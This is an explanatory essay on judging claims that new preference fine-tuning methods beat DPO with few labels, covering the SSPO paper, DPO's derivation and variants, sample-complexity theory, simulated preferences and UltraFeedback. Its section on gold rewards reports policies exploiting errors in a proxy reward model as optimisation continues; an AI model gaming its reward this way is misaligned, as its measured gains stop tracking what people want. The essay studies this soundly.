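# Evaluating preference fine-tuning of language models when preference data are scarce

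## What a claim to beat DPO with few preference labels contains

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers take prompts with two responses each, ask a person or another model which response is better, and train the language model to produce responses like the better ones more often. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple way to do this, known as DPO, which soon became widely used and a common baseline for newer methods.

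Labels are the expensive part of preference fine-tuning. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) estimate that an expert comparison takes 5 to 10 minutes and costs 10 to 30 dollars. Many papers therefore propose methods that should need fewer labels than DPO. The usual evidence is a table in which the new method outscores DPO after training on a small dataset. How strong this evidence is depends on details that the headline claim rarely includes.

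### One published claim

Lee and colleagues' abstract is a fair example. Their method, SSPO, adds its own labels to ordinary unlabelled responses. With Mistral-7B-Instruct as the model and 1% of UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data, SSPO "consistently surpasses strong baselines trained on 10% of UltraFeedback". This leaves six things open: the starting model, the labels, any other data, the tuning, the scoring and the role of chance. The body of the paper gives most of these details, and they change how the claim reads.

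Mistral-7B-Instruct could already follow instructions before this experiment. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) scored it without further training at 17.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which a judge model compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Lee and colleagues' DPO baseline scored 17.0% after training on 1% of the data and 18.0% after 10%. The two groups' set-ups may differ a little, but DPO seems to have barely changed the model's score. If so, beating DPO here is close to beating no training. Whether the claim holds also depends on the model. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SSPO scored 14.8% using 1% of the data, while one baseline, KTO, scored 16.7% using 10%.

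The percentages stand for 611 and 6,113 labelled pairs. Both counts rightly include the validation data, since a label budget is the number of labels a method may use, including those used to tune it. The percentages alone would have been hard to interpret because datasets differ in size. In the same paper, 1% of a business dataset is 125 pairs and 1% of a medical one is 1,093.

SSPO also used 20,786 unpaired responses from another dataset, UltraChat. Unpaired responses have no comparison response and no preference label. In the 1% setting, there were about 34 of them for every labelled pair. The plain DPO baseline used none of them, so some of SSPO's lead may come from the extra text rather than from how SSPO labels it.

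Lee and colleagues searched a wide range of learning rates and reported the best for each method. For Mistral on 1% of the data, DPO used one pass at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and SSPO used two passes at a rate twenty times higher. With batches of 64, one pass over at most 611 pairs gives DPO no more than ten updates, which is consistent with its scoring like the untrained model. DPO's own main setting, the coefficient β explained below, stayed at 0.1 in every configuration they list.

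The claim that SSPO "consistently" beats the baselines holds on only one of the three scores in the paper's main table. That score is the length-controlled win rate, which corrects statistically for the judge's bias toward long answers. The headline comparison uses it, with 26.7% for SSPO trained on 1% of the data and 19.1% for the best baseline trained on 10%. That baseline is SPA, in which the model labels new responses that it generates. SPA is ahead of SSPO on the raw win rate, by 18.7% to 18.1%, and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10, by 7.8 to 7.7.

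That table gives one number per cell and no error bars. Luck in the choice of prompts probably can't explain a reported margin of 7.6 points, but it could easily explain one of 0.6 points. Readers also can't tell from either figure how much the result would change with a different seed, the number that fixes random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data.

### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

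How well a baseline can use 611 pairs depends on the loss it minimises. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The language model being trained is the policy, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses. Before preference training, the model goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to imitate given responses by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Developers then freeze a copy of the model as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and DPO measures how far the policy has moved from it.

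To turn labels into something trainable, DPO assumes that each response has a hidden quality score, or reward, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952, ties the rewards to the labels:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap widens.

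Before DPO, the usual procedure was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fitted a separate reward model to the labels and then trained the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution lies from the reference model's, and β sets the price of that distance. This objective has an exact solution. It is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward:

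$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues' step was to solve the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Write $h_w$ and $h_l$ for the log-ratios $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the chosen and rejected responses. The negative log-probability of the observed label is then the DPO loss:

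$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)$$

No separate reward model remains, and training needs no fresh samples from the policy.

When the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one, the policy gives the chosen response about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it, and the rejected response about 0.37 times. The gap between the log-ratios is 3, so at β = 0.1 the modelled preference is σ(0.3) ≈ 0.574 and the loss is about 0.55. The loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69 at the start of training, when the policy and reference model are identical, so this fairly large change in the policy reduces the loss only slightly. A modelled preference of 0.9 at this β would require a gap of about 22. At β = 0.5, a gap of 3 already gives 0.82.

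The example also shows why the loss alone is not enough to judge DPO. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 have the same gap of 3 and so the same loss, even though training has made the chosen response less probable. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of his post-training course that this happens in real runs. He also recalls that after DPO appeared in May 2023, people took until about the autumn to find the data and settings that made it work, which is a reason to ask how much effort went into a paper's DPO baseline.

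### Four variants of the loss

Papers on training with few preference labels usually compare their methods against several DPO variants, four of which come up repeatedly. These variants still train directly on preferences but change the loss.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) bears most directly on scarce labels. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a response that people prefer 80% of the time. With only a few labels, all of them may well favour it. The data then show a preference of 100%, and the DPO loss is lowest when the rejected response has probability zero, whatever the value of β. Stopping early can prevent this in practice, but the loss itself does not. IPO replaces the logarithm with a square:

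$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h_w - h_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The gap now has a finite target, and the loss penalizes overshooting as much as falling short. In the example above, the target is 5, so the gap of 3 gives a loss of 4, as a gap of 7 would.

SimPO, from Meng and colleagues, drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)$$

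Here $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses (the log-probability of the whole response divided by $|y|$, its length in tokens), and γ is a margin by which the chosen response has to beat the rejected one. Meng and colleagues were motivated by a mismatch they measured after DPO training, when the policy gave the chosen response the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

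Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. It does away with the pair. Each example is one response with a mark of desirable or undesirable, and the loss, as *SLIME* (2026) writes it out, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta(h - z_0))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(h - z_0)) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

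with $h$ the log-ratio of that single response. The reference point $z_0$ is the policy's current KL distance from the reference model. If training raises the probability of desirable responses crudely, *KTO* (2024) explains, $z_0$ rises as well and cancels the gain. The two weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let an experimenter compensate when one kind of label is much rarer than the other.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) folds SFT and preference training into one stage:

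$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w\mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\Big(\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{1-p(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{1-p(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

In this formula, $p(y\mid x) = \exp\big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)$ is a length-normalised probability. The first term is ordinary imitation of the chosen response, and the second compares odds where DPO compares probability ratios. *ORPO* (2024) argues that using a probability ratio would suppress rejected responses too strongly in a model that has not yet been through SFT, and that using odds suppresses them less.

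DPO, IPO and KTO need a reference model, while SimPO and ORPO do not. KTO is the only one of the five that can learn from single, unpaired responses, but each response needs a label from a person or a model. Labels from a model are called pseudo-labels, and SSPO trains on them. Plain SFT needs no labels, so an experimenter who wants to train a DPO baseline on the unpaired data too can add an SFT term.

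Giving every method the same β would make the comparison unequal, because β does not mean the same thing in each method. In DPO it multiplies log-ratios summed over a whole response, and 0.1 is a common value. In SimPO it multiplies a per-token average, and Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5. The original ORPO has no such coefficient, though Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, warn that some code uses the name "beta" for the λ in the formula above.

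### The original DPO experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models that are now outdated, the largest with about 6 billion parameters. Their experiments are still worth knowing because they include early forms of most later kinds of evidence. But labels were plentiful, with 170,000 conversations in the dialogue dataset alone. None of the experiments varied the number of labels, so they are not evidence for or against DPO when labels are scarce.

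The first experiment used a known reward. GPT-2-large was trained to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier judged which of two continuations was better, and the same classifier scored the trained policies. Rafailov and colleagues did 22 training runs with different settings and plotted each policy's reward against its KL distance from the reference model. DPO had the highest reward at every distance, beating even a version of PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, that had access to the true reward. Because they compared whole curves, the result is less likely to depend on a lucky or unlucky setting. The experiment's weakness is that a classifier's preferences are far more consistent than people's.

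There was no true reward for summarising Reddit posts, so GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of 0 (temperature controls how random the output is), DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%, its best result. Both started from the same SFT model, which removes one of the doubts about the SSPO claim. Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned DPO's β, so any unfairness in tuning probably put DPO at a disadvantage. On news articles, which neither policy had seen in preference training, DPO won 36% and PPO won 26% at temperature 0.

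The dialogue experiment had a weaker baseline. No SFT model existed for the task, so the team made one by training Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses. For PPO, they used a published model that others had trained, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model. As a substitute, they drew 128 responses from the SFT model for each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO matched or beat this substitute with far less computation, which is a respectable result, but the experiment did not compare DPO with a well-trained PPO policy.

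Rafailov and colleagues also compared GPT-4's judgments with those of human raters, using summaries from DPO and PPO. The human raters preferred DPO's summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 54% of the time when the prompt asked which summary was better and more concise, but only 47% of the time when the prompt left out conciseness, so a comparison using only the simpler prompt would have put PPO ahead. They used the first prompt for their main results because its results were closer to the human raters'. On individual comparisons, GPT-4 with that prompt agreed with a human about as often as two humans agreed with each other (67% and 65%).

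## Theory and simulated preferences

### One label per pair

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so a dataset of 611 such pairs looks like 611 certain preferences. This is the worst case for the overfitting that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe, in which the labels make an uncertain preference look certain. In their 80% example, five people labelling the same pair would all favour the better response about a third of the time, but a single label always gives an observed preference of 100%, and one time in five it is for the wrong response.

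The Bradley-Terry model produces a preference of exactly 1 only when the reward gap is infinite. In the exact solution that DPO shares with RLHF, the ratio between the two responses is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\; e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))/\beta}$$

As the gap grows without limit, the ratio goes to zero whatever the value of β, because an infinite gap divided by β is still infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think two-stage RLHF suffers less from this in practice. Developers regularise the reward model, so its rewards stay finite. A reward model that underfits its labels also keeps the final policy closer to the reference, but DPO has no separate reward model to underfit.

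Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reach a similar result without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. They assume instead that chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then proportional to

$$\Big(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\Big)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

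In a small dataset, most responses appear once. A response that appears only as a rejected one has an estimated $\pi_w$ of zero, which remains zero when raised to any positive power.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked their argument in a simulation with three possible responses, a, b and c, and no prompt. The data contained one comparison for each pair, and together these ranked a over b over c. They trained for 18,000 steps with ten seeds. The DPO policy put all its probability on a at every β they tried, while the IPO policy stayed near the uniform reference policy when β was large.

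This carries over to a language model only if two conditions hold. First, training has to last long enough. The simulation ran for 18,000 steps on three comparisons, which is very long. The DPO baseline in the SSPO paper had only about ten updates, so it was more likely undertrained than overfitted. Second, the model has to be able to fit all the labels at once. In the simulation every response has its own parameter, but in a language model all prompts share parameters, so fitting one label can interfere with fitting labels on similar prompts. A model with 7 billion parameters can probably fit 611 pairs anyway, and from then on the loss keeps falling as long as the gaps keep growing. If so, DPO's quality on a small dataset should rise and then fall during training, and a fixed number of passes could end training before or after the peak.

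When DPO lowers the probability of a rejected response, the lost probability need not go to the chosen response. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) finds that the gradient of the DPO loss lowers the rejected response's probability faster than it raises the chosen one's. The loss depends on the logarithm of each probability, so its slope with respect to a probability $p$ is proportional to $1/p$. A small reduction in the rejected response's probability therefore lowers the loss more when that probability is already low.

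### How many comparisons a reward takes

The overfitting argument describes a way to fail but gives no number of labels. For that, the usual starting point is a bound from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the prompt and response, that the features are known and fixed, and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. For a language model, the features would be the outputs of its last hidden layer. Only the weights have to be learned, and the learner picks those that make the observed labels most probable. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

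$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat{\Delta}_i-\Delta_i\big)^2 \;\le\; C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the true reward gap in pair $i$, $\hat{\Delta}_i$ is the estimated gap and $n$ is the number of labels. Four times as many labels halve the typical error.

The bound's rate is useful but its absolute level is not, at least for small datasets. Mistral-7B's last hidden layer has 4,096 dimensions, so with 611 labels $d/n$ is about 6.7 before including the constant. The constant grows with the largest reward the model allows, and if rewards can reach 5 it includes a factor of more than 20,000. Learning from 611 pairs may still work, because the features of sensible text probably vary in far fewer than 4,096 directions, but the bound wouldn't explain that success.

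Zhu and colleagues also prove that a good reward estimate can lead to a bad policy. They construct a problem with four possible responses, one of which rarely appears in the data. A policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, however many labels there are. This happens because an estimate based on very little data can be too high by chance, and the policy then picks that response. As a remedy, they analyse pessimism, which lowers the estimated reward of responses that the data cover poorly. In the same problem, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of labels $n$ grows.

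DPO also has a coverage problem. Pan and colleagues prove that a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves a good response's probability unchanged if that response could never appear in the comparisons. This result is idealised, because any update to a real network also shifts the probability of responses outside the data, but the preference labels don't determine the direction of that shift.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, give a bound for DPO itself, and it drops the assumption that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. It limits how far DPO's expected loss lies above the lowest possible loss, and it has four terms:

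- an approximation error, which larger networks reduce
- a term for preferences that fit no single score per response
- a term for the flexibility of the network, which larger networks can increase
- a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$

The second term is new. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each 70% of the time. The order is consistent, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three probabilities. Log-odds add up under that model, so the first two preferences imply that A beats C about 84% of the time. Neither more labels nor a larger network removes this error. Wills and colleagues prove that it sets a lower bound on DPO's loss when the scores are bounded and the preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

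Their bound also applies to a kind of accuracy, namely how often training shifts the ratio of two responses' probabilities towards the response that people prefer. With 611 labels, 95% confidence and scores limited to between −1 and 1, the sampling term alone allows this accuracy to be up to 68 percentage points below the best possible. Even a coin flip is never more than 50 points below the best possible. Reducing the term to 5 points would take about 21 million labels. Neither figure is in the paper, but both follow from its formula, leaving out the other three terms. Worst-case bounds of this kind are usually loose, so they describe how errors scale but can't show whether 611 or 6,113 pairs should be enough for DPO.

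### When a separate reward model needs fewer labels

A rival to DPO could also win because DPO uses its labels less efficiently than a separate reward model would. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that this can happen. In their example a response has just two tokens, and the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model has to find those $k$ weights. DPO's policy has to choose the first token before the second exists, so its score for the first token must also include the value of whatever may follow. That value depends on the reference model's probabilities and in general involves all $d$ features. Ignoring constants, the squared errors compare as follows:

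$$\text{reward model: } \frac{k\log d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n}$$

The theory relies on strong assumptions that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, rewards are linear in the features, and the weights for the second token are already known. The difference disappears if the policy scores whole responses rather than tokens.

The advantage is also smaller than it looks from the formulas. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. With 4,096 features, the two rates then differ by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.9, again ignoring constants. The proof that DPO can't do better than $d/n$ applies only when $n$ is at least on the order of $d^2$, or about 17 million labels in this case.

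The rate above for the reward model requires a search for the best set of $k$ features, which is generally impractical with thousands of features. For a practical estimator that penalises large weights, Shi and colleagues prove an error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is larger than $d/n$ once $n$ reaches $d^2$. The theorem therefore establishes that DPO can use labels inefficiently, but not that an ordinary reward model outperforms it at 611 pairs.

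Their experiment comes closer to that question. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a now long-outdated model with 774 million parameters, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for which response is better and which is safer. From the same starting model, they trained either a reward model or a DPO policy on 1,000 to 9,000 labels, with three seeds, and compared the reward model with the reward implied by DPO's log-ratios. The reward model did better as the number of labels fell, on both kinds of label. This is direct evidence about scarcity, but it covers only one small model and measures the quality of the learned rewards, not of the responses. The reward model must still be used to train a policy, and the four-response example shows how that step can go wrong.

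With unlimited data, whether RLHF or DPO performs better depends on whether the reward model or the policy is too simple. Shi and colleagues show that RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the ideal policy. DPO does at least as well as RLHF when the policy can represent the ideal policy but the reward model can't represent the true reward. When both models fall short, either method can perform better. A result against DPO at one model size may therefore not hold at another, even when data aren't scarce.

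### The theorem behind SSPO

The results so far concern DPO and reward learning in general, but papers on methods for scarce labels often add theorems about those methods. SSPO gives an unpaired response the pseudo-label "winning" if its reward is above a threshold and "losing" otherwise. Lee and colleagues support this with a theorem that, under certain conditions, some threshold separates all the chosen responses in the labelled data from all the rejected ones.

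The theorem assumes that the rewards of chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions with means $\mu_w > \mu_l$, and that both are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution. The variance proxies $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_l^2$ play the part of the variances. The threshold lies a distance $t_1$ above the lower mean and $t_2$ below the upper one. It separates all $n$ pairs with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if

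$$n\Big(e^{-t_1^2/2\sigma_l^2}+e^{-t_2^2/2\sigma_w^2}\Big)\le \alpha, \qquad \mu_w-\mu_l = t_1+t_2$$

With 611 pairs, equal variance proxies and 95% confidence, $t_1 = t_2 = t$ by symmetry, and the condition becomes $t \ge \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2\times 611/0.05)} \approx 4.5\sigma$. The two means therefore have to be about 9σ apart. Lee and colleagues don't give this number, but it follows from their condition. An exact calculation for normal distributions still requires nearly 8σ, so the large gap isn't mainly due to a loose inequality. For comparison, if the rewards were normal and independent with means 1σ apart, the chosen response would have the higher reward in 76% of pairs. At 9σ, it would practically never have the lower reward. The required gap also grows with the number of pairs, from about 7σ with 10 pairs to 10σ with 6,113, because one threshold has to separate more responses without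 a mistake.

Lee and colleagues give the example of a Mistral model trained on 1,255 pairs of business data, for which the condition requires about 9.3σ. The rewards they plot start out nowhere near this. They describe "significant overlap" between the chosen and rejected rewards at around step 100, with a clear margin emerging later. If the plotted responses are training pairs, the later margin is weak support for the method, because a model that had simply memorised its labels would produce the same plot.

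A more basic problem is that the theorem concerns the labelled responses, which don't need pseudo-labels. SSPO applies its threshold to UltraChat responses, which answer different prompts. Its reward is the average log-probability per token, which also varies with topic and style, so a threshold that separates every labelled pair could still misclassify many UltraChat responses.

The algorithm requires much less than the theorem does. It estimates the two reward distributions by smoothing the rewards in each batch, picks the threshold with the fewest expected errors, and gives the unpaired data little weight at first. This may well work when the rewards overlap. Lee and colleagues call the theorem a "conceptual foundation", which seems about right, and the evidence for SSPO has to come from experiments.

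### A task with a known answer

The simplest of those experiments uses artificial preferences. Each prompt consists of ten random English words, and the shortest word always counts as better than the longest. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2-small on 10, 50 or 100 labelled pairs, and also gave SSPO 1,000 unpaired examples. To test how wrong labels affect the methods, they swapped the chosen and rejected words in 10%, 30% or 50% of the labelled pairs. The table gives accuracy on test data, where guessing would score 0.5.

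| Labels swapped | DPO, 10 pairs | DPO, 50 | DPO, 100 | SSPO, 10 pairs | SSPO, 50 | SSPO, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.743 | 0.777 | 0.846 | 0.841 | 0.879 | 0.960 |
| 10% | 0.695 | 0.742 | 0.783 | 0.840 | 0.812 | 0.931 |
| 30% | 0.673 | 0.665 | 0.682 | 0.698 | 0.739 | 0.733 |
| 50% | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.554 | 0.757 | 0.656 | 0.563 |

SSPO scores highest in every column. The last row can't show that it is robust to noise, although Lee and colleagues interpret the lower rows that way. With half the labels swapped, the labelled data favour short words exactly as often as long ones. Exchanging "short" and "long" throughout would leave the data looking the same, so no method can learn from these labels which one is right. SSPO's 0.757 with 10 pairs must come from something other than the labels, or from luck.

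One candidate is the unpaired data. If most of the 1,000 examples have short words as responses, training on them teaches the model to favour short words, regardless of the labels. If the examples are an even mixture, they could help the model tell short words from long ones but not learn which to prefer.

GPT-2 may also favour short words before any training. SSPO's pseudo-labels would then amplify this bias, since responses that already have high rewards would be labelled "winning" and training would raise their rewards further. The baseline results are weak evidence of such a bias, since the nine DPO, ORPO and SimPO scores with half the labels swapped range from 0.534 to 0.594, all above 0.5. Scoring GPT-2 before any training would show how large the bias is.

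Lee and colleagues kept the version of each model with the lowest validation loss and reported the best settings, but they don't make clear whether they also swapped the validation labels. If they left those labels correct, the validation data contained the information that the training data lacked. Suppose that each run is equally likely to learn "short" or "long". The chance that at least one of ten runs with different settings learns "short" is then 99.9%, and correct validation labels would make it possible to identify that run. SSPO would gain more from this than DPO, because Lee and colleagues tuned two settings for SSPO and only the learning rate for DPO.

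Luck probably affects the scores too. With 10 pairs, SSPO scores higher with half the labels swapped (0.757) than with 30% swapped (0.698). Better labels should not make a method worse, so differences of 6 points may be within the noise of a single run.

The experiment is still useful, because the row with no information is a control that measures how much of a score doesn't depend on the labels. With 10 correct pairs, SSPO scores 8 points above its own control and DPO scores 17 points above its control. With 100 pairs, SSPO is 40 points above and DPO 29. These differences are only a rough guide, since labels that cancel out may also lower the control's score. Still, they suggest that little of SSPO's lead at 10 pairs comes from better use of the labels, while much of its lead at 100 pairs may. Another check would be to swap all the labels, including the validation labels. A model that follows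 its labels should then prefer long words about as reliably as it preferred short ones before.

### Gold rewards and over-optimisation

Word length is far simpler than what people judge in real responses. A stronger design replaces the human raters with a large reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as this "gold" standard. It scored pairs of responses from a policy, and the higher-scoring response always became the chosen one. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside 10% for validation, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised against a proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws many responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

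With simulated preferences, the experimenter can compute the gold score of any policy at any point, at almost no cost. Human raters could not supply nearly as many judgments. The experimenter can also vary the number of labels while keeping everything else fixed.

As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. This is over-optimisation. The policy finds responses on which the proxy is wrong in its favour. Writing $D$ for the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ for positive fitted constants that differ between the two methods, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

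$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = D\,(a - bD), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = D\,(a - b\log D)$$

The first curve peaks at $D = a/2b$ and the second at $\log D = a/b - 1$. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of labels, which is rarer in this literature. More labels gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times did not improve results, but using four times as much data did. This does not establish 2,000 as a general minimum. The models date from 2022, and Gao and colleagues note that some of their other internal results conflict on whether larger models pass the threshold with fewer labels. Shi and colleagues' reward models, which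 started from a fine-tuned model, learned something from 1,000 labels. The result is still a reason to test several label counts, because a comparison at a single count below such a threshold could find all methods equally bad, and one just above it could exaggerate a small difference in efficiency.

DPO over-optimises even though it trains no proxy that a policy could exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, another method that trains directly on preferences, in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. All three methods over-optimised, with similar trends at different KL distances. IPO's finite target removes the infinite gaps described above, but it does not constrain responses outside the data, where the probability taken from rejected responses may end up.

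Comparing methods at a single checkpoint can be misleading, because a method that moves away from the reference model faster will reach its peak sooner, and the ranking then depends on when the experimenter stops. Comparing whole curves of gold score against KL distance is better. However, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL distance than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain, so equal distance doesn't mean equal optimisation when the methods differ a lot. They also found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping and didn't raise the gold score attainable at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on the settings.

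Newer theoretical work tries to prevent over-optimisation by building in pessimism. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes a DPO variant called PEPO. The number of labels it needs depends on how well the data cover the responses of one good policy, rather than those of every policy that training might reach. This is the same idea as Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic reward, but without a reward model. The proof holds in a tabular setting, where every response has its own parameter, which is quite different from a language model. Two earlier methods also have guarantees that depend on the coverage of a single policy, and those guarantees extend to more general models. One, χ²PO, changes the regularisation, and the other only adds an SFT term to DPO. If an SFT term alone protects against over-optimisation,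 then evaluations of a new method that includes one should compare it with DPO plus an SFT term.

### What gold labels leave out

Some studies replace people with an ordinary language model rather than a reward model. AlpacaFarm, a 2023 simulator, does this. Lee and colleagues warn that the simulating model may pass its biases on to the models it helps train. A gold reward model carries the same risk. It imitates human raters imperfectly, so a policy can exploit its mistakes while the gold score keeps rising. In Gao and colleagues' study, the gold and proxy models also shared the GPT-3 architecture, which may make the gold model's preferences easier for a proxy to learn than human preferences.

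Gold labels are also less noisy than human ones. Gao and colleagues tried sampling labels according to the gold model's confidence, but found the results noisier and used deterministic labels. In the original DPO experiments, two people judging the same summaries agreed 65% of the time. If all the comparisons were equally hard, each person would side with the majority about 77% of the time, and a label of that quality carries about 0.23 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a deterministic label. By this rough calculation, 611 gold labels carry as much information as about 2,700 human ones, so a method that works with 611 labels in simulation may need a much larger human dataset.

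Sampling the labels at random would fix that problem but create another. If the probabilities are the usual sigmoid of the difference in gold scores, the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as DPO assumes, and the error floor that Wills and colleagues describe can't appear. But real raters value different things, so their pooled preferences may not fit any single score.

Simulated noise also tends to affect different pairs than human disagreement does. Swapping labels at random, as in the word-length task, affects easy and hard pairs equally, whereas people presumably disagree most about close pairs. A method that filters out implausible labels can catch a swapped label on an easy pair because the label conflicts with the rest of the data. A wrong label on a close pair conflicts much less, so the method could look robust in simulation but gain little from filtering human data.

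## Experiments on small samples of preference data

Most studies of scarce labels use real datasets rather than simulations. Experimenters usually take a large public dataset of labeled preferences, keep a small part of the labels, train the new method and DPO on that part, and compare the two policies on a benchmark. This costs little because the labels are already paid for, and other groups can repeat it. Experimenters can also train DPO on the full dataset to see how much it loses from having fewer labels. The dataset is usually UltraFeedback, whose paired version has about 61,000 preference pairs.

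### Where UltraFeedback's labels come from

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. For each instruction, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker open models such as Alpaca-7B, and had each model write one response. GPT-4 then scored the four responses side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It followed a written standard for every score and had to explain each score it gave.

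Cui and colleagues count 340,025 comparisons implied by the scores. The paired versions keep only one comparison per prompt, so a random sample of 2,000 pairs covers about 2,000 different prompts. The label on each pair records which response GPT-4 scored higher, without any human comparison of the two.

To test how well GPT-4 can substitute for human judges, Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 comparisons, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. Ties were allowed, so random answers would agree a third of the time. GPT-4's judgments matched a single student's 59.7% of the time on average, while the students' judgments matched one another's between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4 predicts one person's preferences about as well as another person does.

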